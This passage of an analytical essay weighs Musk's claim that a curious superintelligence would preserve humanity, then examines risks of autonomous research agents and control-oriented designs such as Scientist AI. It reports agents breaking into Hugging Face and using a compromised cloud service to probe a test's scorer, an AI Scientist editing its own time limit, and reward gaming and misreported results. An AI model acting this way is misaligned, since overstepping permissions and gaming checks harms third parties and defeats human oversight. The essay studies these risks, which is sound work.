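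In December Musk gave a different reason for keeping people, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026). Humans are resilient, so they could be a safeguard if digital intelligence turned out to be fragile. This would make people useful to the AI whether or not it found them interesting, but only until it had built a better safeguard.

### Being curious about everything

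Even if the first premise is true and the AI is curious about people, its curiosity may not protect them. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this seldom benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might also let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

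Curiosity about everything makes the problem worse, because such an AI would want to know how people behave in famines and under tyrants as well as in peaceful, prosperous countries. It could answer only some of these questions by leaving people alone.

Musk also says that the AI would have to be rigorously truth-seeking, because physics exposes mistakes, as when a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel replied that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, and nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk answered that a scientist trapped in a system need not believe in it, and cited Wernher von Braun, who he said only wanted to go to the Moon. The example seems to help Patel more than Musk, because von Braun's interest in space did not protect the concentration-camp prisoners who built his V-2 rockets, thousands of whom died.

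Another objection is that an AI could make the universe easier to understand by removing the complicated parts. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi (2026) points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander similarly imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and empties the solar system to be certain of every fact about it.

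These examples count against an AI that wants to have no unanswered questions, but not against the information seeker, which values learning and would learn almost nothing from an outcome it had arranged itself. The two might behave alike during training, though, so developers who rewarded curious behaviour could easily produce the first kind by mistake.

### What else the AI could make

Humanity may be more interesting than rocks, but a superintelligence could make other things from the same atoms. Patel asked Musk whether people were the most interesting thing it could make. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that a small increase in the number of identical robots would teach the AI very little, while losing humanity would remove something unlike anything else it had. Zvi answered that the AI could make the robots different from one another.

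Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online supplement to their book. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It would have better options than keeping people for their symmetrical bodies and the many car wheels they make. It could arrange the same atoms into much more symmetrical objects, or build factories that made wheels without people. They think the same is true of an AI that values truth, and that the mistake of expecting it to keep people is harder to notice only because "truth" sounds nicer than "symmetry".

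*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that an AI that liked studying minds could build new ones to study, and that for almost any set of preferences, the most fascinating possible minds would not be human. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard people more appealing than humans.

This shows that humans are very unlikely to be the most interesting things possible, but the AI could study more than one thing. It could, for example, put the lizard people on Mars. Patel suggested that humans might stay on Earth while a million varieties of robot got star systems of their own. The existence of something more interesting would therefore endanger people only if the AI wanted to put it on Earth, or wanted Earth's matter and energy as well as everything else.

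### What the AI would gain from Earth

Musk asked how many extra robots or solar cells the AI would get by eliminating humanity, and said the number would be very small. The bodies of everyone alive weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, about a fifth as much as the steel the world makes each year. But people also need air, farmland and daylight, so to keep them the AI would have to leave most of Earth's surface much as it is and give up whatever else it could do with the planet.

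For an information seeker that already had the rest of the solar system, this might be almost nothing. Suppose, as in the previous section, that each tenfold increase in resources brings it only ten more bits. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so giving up that share would lose the AI

10 × log₁₀ [1 / (1 − 1/2,200,000,000)] ≈ 0.000000002 bits

Even if each tenfold increase brought the AI ten billion bits, it would lose only about two bits by sparing humanity. Eight billion people could surely teach it more than that. This is probably the best argument for Musk's third premise, and it holds even if the AI could make millions of things more interesting than people.

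The result is very different if returns don't diminish. An AI that counted the results of coin flips as knowledge could use Earth's share of sunlight to record up to 6 × 10³⁷ flips a second. That is about 7,000 trillion times as many bits as it would get from people, even if each person supplied a trillion bits a second. Musk's premise also fails for an AI that has no factories in space yet, because Earth would then be nearly everything it had.

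### How long people would stay informative

Under the third premise, the AI would also lose a great deal of information by removing humanity. Alexander doubts that this would remain true for long. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, he says, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

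An AI could also learn most general facts about people from a small number of them. A random survey of 10,000 people can usually estimate the share who hold some opinion to within about one percentage point, and questioning the other eight billion would improve the estimate only slightly. The AI would need everyone only if it wanted to know about each individual.

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy their bodies and study simulations instead. Many might be crude, like the residents of the computer game SimCity, who consist of little more than preferences about traffic. He does not know whether more detailed simulations would be conscious, and he says the AI would not care.

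Simulating people could well use fewer resources than keeping living people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while Earth receives about 21 million watts of sunlight per person. Even if a simulated person needed a thousand times as much power as a brain, the AI could run about a thousand simulated people on one living person's share of sunlight. It could also restart a simulated society from the same point, change one thing and compare the results, which it could never do with the real one.

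Musk might reply that humanity keeps changing. The AI could not learn from a scan made today what music people will write in a thousand years, and the history of a simulated humanity would soon diverge from the real one. This would matter to an AI that cared about the future of these particular people, but an AI that wanted general knowledge about intelligent life could learn as much from the simulated history. Musk's argument includes no reason for such an AI to prefer the real one.

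Musk made a similar point about our own situation in the October interview with Walter Isaacson. He said that if we are living in a simulation, "any simulations that are boring will be truncated", so the most important thing is not to be boring (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*). If he is right about whoever runs simulations, people who depended on an AI's curiosity would also have to avoid being boring, whether they were simulated or not.

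The AI might also keep humanity only as a record. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about its history might preserve human brains in something like amber, or store a digital file of how our atoms had been arranged. It could then take Earth's matter and still have the information, avoiding most of the loss that Musk's third premise relies on.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the most plausible story they know in which humans live on after such an AI takes over begins with a record of this kind. The AI's probes eventually meet distant aliens who have a superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the record and run digital humans for their own purposes, in a kind of alien zoo. These humans could then debate whether everyone had technically died. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending.

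### Schmidhuber's more hopeful prediction

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a measure of curiosity. In an interview summarised by VoiceRank, he predicts that AI scientists far more intelligent than people will be fascinated by how they came to exist and will want to protect life, but he expects them to be more interested in other superintelligences and in expanding through space.

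He has often made the second half of this prediction in his own words. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he says that AIs will spread into space because "the bulk of resources" lies outside Earth's thin biosphere, and that they could eventually colonise the whole Milky Way. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he predicted that AI scientists would explore the galaxy out of curiosity and choose their own goals. He added that people would play little part in this, "but that's ok".

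He is right that most resources are in space, but AIs might still use a great deal of Earth before most of them left. Even if they later had no interest in Earth, they might still damage it, just as people building a road can kill ants they have no interest in.

An AI fascinated by its origins might preserve the evidence of them without protecting future people. The best sources on how AI began would be old computers, research papers and the memories of people alive at the time, and someone born in the year 3000 would have little to add.

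In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to an earlier version of the idea. Schmidhuber had suggested building AIs whose overriding goal was to find simple explanations for everything they observed. He thought such AIs would value science and art, and so would see humans as natural allies. After a talk in 2009, Yudkowsky gave him the counterexample that an AI could satisfy this goal by building a device that produced complicated output from a simple starting number, and then revealed the number.

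For example, a device might print a million apparently random digits that a short program could regenerate from a 30-digit seed. Before learning the seed, the AI would have to store all million digits. Afterwards it could store just the program and the seed, which would be enormous compression progress. It could repeat this with millions of devices every second, without any science, art or people. This is a strong objection to the goal of compression progress. It is weaker against the information seeker, which would gain at most the seed's information from each device, but even that might be easier to obtain than anything people could tell it.

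Schmidhuber has also been less reassuring. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expects AIs to have many different goals, "often at least partially conflicting with those of humans", and says that physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help AIs to multiply and become dominant. He says the survivors will decide in hindsight which values are good. On this account, AIs that protected life would have to compete successfully with AIs that didn't, and setting aside land and sunlight for people would be a handicap.

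### Surviving and living well

Even if curiosity led a superintelligence to keep humanity in some form, the people alive today might not survive, and those who did might not have good lives.

| What the AI does | Do living people survive? | Could their lives be good? | When curiosity alone would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | Yes | Yes | Undisturbed people teach it more than any experiment would |
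| Keeps a reserve | Some do | Perhaps, within limits | A small population teaches it nearly as much as a large one |
| Experiments on people | Some do, for a time | Probably not | Experiments teach it more than watching |
| Runs simulations | No | Unknown | Copies are cheaper or easier to compare |
| Stores a record | No | No | It may want to look something up later |

Only the first row resembles what Musk hopes for. For that outcome to last, the AI would have to keep finding undisturbed people informative for as long as they existed, and they would have to pose no serious threat to its research. Musk told Patel that an AI has to exist to understand the universe. This gives the AI a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off or build a rival. It could do so without killing people, perhaps by preventing them from making advanced computers, but they would then live in something closer to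 a reserve.

When Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that we have made protected zones for them and chosen not to exterminate them. That is true, but chimpanzees are still endangered, and American laboratories spent decades infecting captive ones with hepatitis. Curiosity about chimpanzees motivated some of that treatment. The protected zones exist largely because some people care what happens to the animals.

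Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would keep us alive and well only if it cared about us at least a little, and they compare our position to that of farmed chickens. Farms put hens in extremely unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get as many eggs as possible. Breeders also produced chickens with breasts so heavy that the birds can't walk. Some people press the farms to do better, but only because they care about the hens as well as the eggs. In the same way, an AI that wanted interesting behaviour from people might confine them with as few resources as possible and breed them to be more interesting.

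This conclusion is convincing about whether people would have good lives, but slightly too strong about whether they would survive. As the calculation above shows, an AI with the whole solar system and steeply diminishing returns might leave Earth alone to gain a few bits of information. But people would have to survive until the AI had the solar system, and nothing would stop it from trying a more informative treatment later.

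If a curious superintelligence started to vivisect people, they might be unable to stop it. Alexander therefore recommends first building an AI that follows orders. Its owners could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began to harm people this way, which they could not do if curiosity were its final goal. Musk would presumably answer that an AI will stop following orders once it is vastly more intelligent than the people who give them. If so, its goals have to be safe from the beginning, and curiosity does not appear to be safe enough.

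Musk himself has suggested adding other values. In the December interview, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he proposed that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's total freedom of action. An AI with this goal would have a reason to avoid tanks and control groups. But the total can rise while some people lose their freedom, and the quickest way to raise it might be to create many more people.

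## Risks of autonomous research agents

An AI system's research can do harm even if the system isn't superintelligent or curious. A system that studies batteries could start a fire, and one that studies computer security could break into a hospital's network. These risks come from how research agents work, so they apply to agents that companies already use as well as to a future superintelligence.

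### The research loop

Scientists automated the basic loop of research about two decades ago. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam worked with several rival hypotheses at once, chose experiments to help distinguish between them, and ran those experiments with laboratory equipment. It then used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis and choose the next experiments.

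People decided that the robot scientist Adam would study yeast genes. A more autonomous agent may choose its own questions, data and machines, for example when a company asks it to find a longer-lasting battery.

| Step | What the agent does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Picks a new material to study | It picks one that will make a good paper but could never work in a battery |
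| Plan | Designs the tests | It leaves out a comparison with existing batteries, or a fire precaution |
| Act | Runs the tests | It reads a rival company's private files or uses someone else's computers |
| Measure | Records how long each battery lasts | It relies on a simulation that makes a useless material look good |
| Revise | Keeps, changes or drops its ideas | It explains away a failure and bases the next round on a false result |

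Mistakes at one step carry over to the next. If an agent gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it has about a 77% chance of completing one round without an error, but only about an 8% chance of completing ten.

King points out that nature does not try to deceive scientists. Physical tests are also hard to game, since a battery either holds its charge or doesn't. Simulations and automatic scorers are easier to game. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that agents are particularly good at finding flaws that let them earn a reward without doing what the designers wanted. An agent whose success depends on a scorer therefore has a reason to study the scorer, as hundreds of agents did in July 2026.

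### Information nobody had authorised them to gather

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

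Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They had worked out which answers would pass the test, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents spent days investigating it and broke into a real company in the process.

The agents seem to have done research as a means to an end. They were trying to pass a test, and they studied whatever seemed likely to help. Their activity inside Hugging Face fell sharply after many of the runs had ended and the search had turned up nothing useful about scoring. An agent that investigates only because it expects to use the answers should stop at that point, whereas a curious agent could have found plenty to explore there.

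The evidence is somewhat ambiguous because the attack's main coordinators were among the agents whose runs ended, and it is unclear how much of the drop came from a loss of interest. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run tests for the group, so wanting to raise their own scores can't explain everything they did. METR attributes the wider cooperation partly to a general inclination to help other agents, but the group's research was still about passing tests.

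METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long records. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour. Their findings therefore don't rule out that these models also have some interest in inquiry.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. The formula for the value of information helps explain how this can happen, because it has no term for permission. A private file is worth as much to an agent as a public one that would improve its decisions equally. The agent will leave the private file alone only if its goals give weight to other people's boundaries, or if it expects opening the file to do it more harm than good.

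### Resources nobody had offered

An early case of an agent taking extra resources was much less serious. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that automated computer-based research from the first idea to a simulated peer review. When some experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. The limit was in code that the system could edit, so it did not have to break into anything.

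The agents in OpenAI's test went further and ran code on a cloud computing service that an outside customer had rented, after that customer's system had been compromised. They used the service for their joint project, so this too was a means to passing the test.

Other agents have underused their budgets. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents six days and $3,000 each in credits for running the model, plus separate credits for experiments. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with a different model, the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing up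 its results.

An agent seeking information would have used its whole budget as long as it expected to learn more. These agents mostly seem to have stopped early because they misjudged time and money. That may be reassuring about how strongly they seek resources, but it is a poor reason to rely on a more capable agent stopping early.

### False results

The same two agents did all the engineering for their projects. Kirgis and colleagues had given them the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a software fault, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work by the standards of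 a leading AI conference, and rejected both papers with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent studied how to detect when a table of new data differs from the kind a model is used to. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five.

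Both agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents could act and measure, but they were bad at the revising step of the loop. They usually responded to objections by adding caveats or making smaller claims, and neither went back to look for a fundamentally different approach, even with days left.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had invented data to make their papers more convincing. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The numbers were mostly sound, but the conclusions didn't follow from them, an error that is harder to find by checking the calculations.

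Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, as they acknowledge. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, but newer models may do better.

Agents that produce claims faster than anyone can check them are much harder to deal with than a couple of bad papers, which experts can easily reject. Suppose that agents test 1,000 ideas, of which ten are right. If each test detects a right idea 80% of the time and wrongly supports a wrong one 5% of the time, the agents will announce about eight true discoveries and 50 false ones. If they independently repeated each successful test once and kept only the ideas it supported again, about six true discoveries and two or three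 false ones would remain.

To repeat a test exactly, other researchers need a record of what the agent did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the logs or random starting numbers needed to reproduce a run. The developers of only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new, although the researchers who classified the systems agreed less often about this than about which files were available.

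Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, show how quickly unchecked work can build up. They told groups of agents to make correct and useful progress on a given subject, and added "do not stop". Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and a computer has verified some of the proofs. Much of the work may therefore be good, but an agent that never stops could start building on it before anyone knows how much of it is correct.

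### Dangerous knowledge

A true result can be dangerous too. Research is "dual-use" if people can apply it to harmful as well as useful ends. For example, Tomašev and colleagues mention AI models that have designed viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses could help doctors treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but similar knowledge about viruses that infect people could help somebody make a weapon.

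Written knowledge may not be enough, however, for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

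The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. From all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

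The trial makes a very large effect on beginners unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Far fewer people finished than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also used models from mid-2025. On the other hand, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone.

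Hong and colleagues tested people who had help from AI, not agents doing research by themselves. If a lack of practical skill held the participants back, an agent connected to a robotic laboratory might not face the same obstacle. King warns that AI scientists could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions".

An agent that pursued information for its own sake would pose another danger, because its objective would measure only how much it learned, not the harm that could result. If it was equally uncertain about what makes a virus spread and what makes a vaccine work, it would value learning either one equally. It might therefore discover something dangerous that nobody had asked about, and nobody could take the result back once the agent had published it.

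### Catastrophic experiments

Physicists have already had to consider whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole, make empty space collapse into a different state, or produce a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert everything it touched. Physicists replied in a safety report that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause similar collisions naturally and far more often.

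Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's long survival is not good evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. Even if such disasters destroyed most planets, everyone alive to think about it would be on a planet that had survived.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on our own survival. If black holes or strangelets often destroyed planets and stars, we should see the results elsewhere, but the other planets and many very old stars are still there. A collapse of empty space is harder to rule out, because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. For that case they used the date when Earth formed.

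Suppose that such collapses strike any given region at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region escapes for t years is then

P(survival) = e^(−t/τ)

Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were much less than a billion years, hardly any regions would have lasted that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, so natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. The RHIC report suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as particle colliders would, which gives a limit on the yearly risk from colliders:

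(1 / 10⁹) × (1 / 10³) = 10⁻¹²

The physicist Adrian Kent objects in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the date gives no information about disasters that can only strike a planet once it exists, because a planet that forms late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that forms early. He is right about asteroids and strangelets, for example. But a collapse of empty space would destroy a region whether or not it contained a planet, and Tegmark and Bostrom most need the argument for this case.

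Kent's other objections are harder to answer. He says that, on the most cautious assumptions, the RHIC report showed only that nature's risk was ten times as high as the collider's, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. He also denies that 10⁻¹² is reassuringly small. Among eight billion people, it means an average of 0.008 deaths a year. If a million times as many people would otherwise live in the future, including them raises the average to about 8,000. In his earlier paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he complains that hardly anyone had asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead.

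Such a small number is also only as reliable as the argument behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that physicists had already run RHIC for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found and repaired the gap in its safety case. Suppose a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk is one in a million a year if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 10⁻⁹ a year, a thousand times the calculated limit.

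Even if the argument is sound, it covers only experiments whose conditions already occur in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not generally apply to disasters that depend on technology, such as engineered microbes. The survival of planets and stars can't show that an experiment is safe if nothing like it has ever happened naturally. The most energetic cosmic ray yet detected carried about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, some 40 million times less than the Planck energy, so cosmic rays provide little evidence that an accelerator built to test quantum gravity would be safe.

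An open-ended researcher would have a particular reason to run risky experiments that create conditions not found in nature. It could often learn what happens under natural conditions just by watching, so much of what it still didn't know would concern conditions that don't occur naturally. A paperclip maker would create those conditions only if the results might improve production enough to justify the danger, whereas an open-ended researcher would value the results in themselves and avoid only the dangers it already suspected.

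### Autonomy, capability and open-endedness

A system can be dangerous without autonomy, although people often attribute all these risks to it. In the trial of laboratory beginners, the participants made every decision and did all the work by hand. Any help the models gave came from the content and clarity of their explanations. A more capable model could make dangerous knowledge easier to use even if it never took an action of its own.

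Autonomy removes chances for a person to step in. Kirgis and colleagues let their agents continue with poor approaches for days, whereas a supervisor who looked at the work on the first evening might have sent them back to explore further. More capable agents may need less of this correction, but they are also more dangerous when they go wrong, because the skills that let them finish a long task also let them carry out a long attack. Such an attack doesn't require curiosity or open-ended inquiry, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had fixed tasks with definite scores.

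An agent pursuing open-ended inquiry would never reach a point where it had done enough. It would have a use for any amount of computing power, and it would produce more and more results for people to check. Small risks would also add up. If each experiment had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.1% after a thousand experiments and about 63% after a million.

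### The benefits of faster science

King expects AI scientists to make research faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and to study systems that are too complicated for people working alone. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI has already helped researchers identify halicin, a new antibiotic. Slowing this work would also lead to deaths. For example, if a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year and agents could make it available a year earlier, stopping them would lead to 100,000 more deaths.

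If we count only people alive today, that benefit would equal the expected harm from a one-in-80,000 chance of human extinction. Ordinary drug research surely carries a much smaller risk, so it would be hard to justify stopping it on these grounds. The case is weaker for an experiment that creates conditions nature has never produced, especially if its main benefit is answering a physics question. The acceptable risk is also much lower if we count future generations.

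Many of the benefits will arrive slowly. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion, and they say clinical testing can take a decade. False papers and cyberattacks need no clinical trials, so some of the harm could come well before the cures. Laboratory work would also slow down someone trying to make a biological weapon, but it would be unwise to rely on that delay as robotic laboratories improve.

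Most of the hoped-for benefits, such as new medicines and better batteries, require capable agents with some autonomy, but not agents that run indefinitely. Loosely defined research can lead to discoveries that nobody would have thought to ask for, as the work of Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents may show, but people can give an agent a broad subject and still limit its time and budget. A company could let an agent study batteries for a year, review the results and then pay for another year. The review would take some time, but it would give the company a chance to find any false results, missing fire precautions or use of other people's computers before the agent continued.

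## Getting answers without an open-ended researcher

A company that pays for an agent's battery research one year at a time limits a system that might otherwise continue the research. Some researchers would rather change the system itself. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wants to build one that answers scientific questions without goals of its own. Cohen and colleagues, who proved that agents exploring without limit usually end up destroyed or incapacitated, designed an agent that leaves the exploring to a mentor.

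### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations instead of acting on the world. They argue that people could lose control of an AI only if it combined intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world, so they try to remove the goals and restrict the means.

One of the system's two parts is a world model, which takes in data and produces theories of cause and effect, each with a probability. A theory gets a high probability if it fits the data and, as in Solomonoff's prior, if it is short. A theory that needed ten more bits to include a hidden agenda would start out 1,024 times less probable.

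The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and gives the probability of an answer. It approximates the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and only one predicts that a new chemical will explode. Ordinary training might produce a network that relies on one theory and ignores the other, whereas Scientist AI should report a probability about halfway between their predictions. The inference machine also keeps no memory between questions, which would make it hard to carry out a long plan.

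Scientist AI proposes experiments using information gain, the measure that defines the information seeker. A separate network suggests experiments, the more informative ones more often. It can learn to do this from simulations, without a laboratory. Scientist AI picks a possible experiment, picks a theory according to its probability, and simulates the result if that theory were true. Many of these simulations show which experiments would best distinguish between the theories. Another copy of Scientist AI then acts as a guardrail, rejecting any experiment that seems too likely to cause harm. People run the remaining experiments and add the results to the data.

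### What LawZero has published

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop this kind of AI (LawZero, 2025). In August, LawZero reported a grant from the Gates Foundation. It has not released a finished Scientist AI, but Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that they are testing each component at increasing scale.

LawZero's main publication so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a mathematical argument for the design's safety. In this version, a Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. An Explainer suggests reasons, which the Predictor evaluates. The Scaffold, which is code that people can inspect, determines what is released.

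LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking whether a recipe would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. It also estimates that releasing this answer would have a 30% chance of causing harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

The Predictor's training follows two unusual rules. Under the first, contextualization, the training data would record that somebody wrote "the Earth is flat", not that the Earth is flat. A million such pages would then teach the Predictor about the people who wrote them. Under the second, consequence invariance, training never rewards a prediction for its effects. A footballer who predicts that his team will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly. The Predictor would gain nothing by doing the same, because training scores it only against a fixed set of past data.

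Some questions about the future have more than one accurate answer. If a trusted system predicted that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail, while a reassuring forecast might keep it open. The Scaffold would choose between these answers by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a search that always arrives at one canonical answer, which would leave the Scaffold no choice to make.

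The safety argument concerns "dangerous" Predictors, meaning those that would raise the risk of some specified harm too far even behind the guardrail. It concludes that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar training scores, before training begins. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training could multiply that share.

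Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm results only if it misses the danger in 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. I think the example makes the danger look far too remote, because a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise emotional dependence, could cause thousands of misses at once.

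The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the doubt is about C and R, which nobody can calculate directly. Tests could show that R is too large but not prove that it is small. Contextualization is still a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built around the Predictor.

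### Whether choosing experiments brings goals back

A system that favours informative experiments seems to have a goal after all. A critic on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if we play the moves it rates highest, even though the program itself hasn't changed. Likewise, if a robotic laboratory automatically ran the experiments that Scientist AI rated most informative, the two together would behave much like the information seeker.

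Bengio and colleagues accept that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. In the 2026 paper, they also answer a broader objection, that any competitive AI would have to run experiments and use tools. They reply that one component can act while another stays honest. People or the Scaffold gather the information, and the Predictor only estimates probabilities. New results go into the data for a later training run, so the current Predictor gets no reward for them. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, developers should reward it for improving the estimates and not for its effects on the world. They concede that training the Predictor itself on live experiments and their consequences would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove.

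This answer works for the Predictor but not for the whole system. A component rewarded for better estimates could still interfere with a measurement to make the result easier to predict. The 2025 proposal describes this danger and suggests having the AI plan as though its own computations were outside the world of the experiment. Separating the parts still helps, because the Predictor has no reason to resist if people refuse to run an experiment, whereas an information seeker would lose something it was trying to get.

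The separation also relies heavily on the guardrail, which would have to estimate the harm from experiments in unfamiliar conditions. It might block many of the most valuable experiments if it is strict, or allow some whose dangers nobody understands if it is lenient.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, takes in observations and rewards like other reinforcement learners, but it also has a mentor who can choose actions for it. Like Inq, it explores more when it expects to learn more, but the mentor does the exploring. For example, an agent running a chemical plant might expect to learn something from making the reactor hotter. Instead of testing this itself, it would hand control to an engineer, who might know that the reactor would explode.

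Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also tested it in a simple simulated world where some mistakes were permanent and the mentor was weak, and it did better than both the mentor and existing agents that explore everything. A weak mentor's attempts can still show a good learner which actions work.

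In return, Mentee loses the guarantee of eventually finding the best strategy. For example, if running a reactor hotter would be safe and twice as productive, but no engineer would dare to try it, Mentee might never find out.

The proof compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from the same position, so it doesn't guarantee that Mentee will avoid an early disaster. After an explosion, the mentor might achieve nothing either. The method also needs a mentor who knows what is safe. An engineer can supervise a chemical plant, but nobody has operated a collider thousands of light years long. Mentee also still tries to maximise reward, so having a mentor doesn't by itself solve the problem of agents taking control of their own reward signals.

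### A budget and a stopping rule

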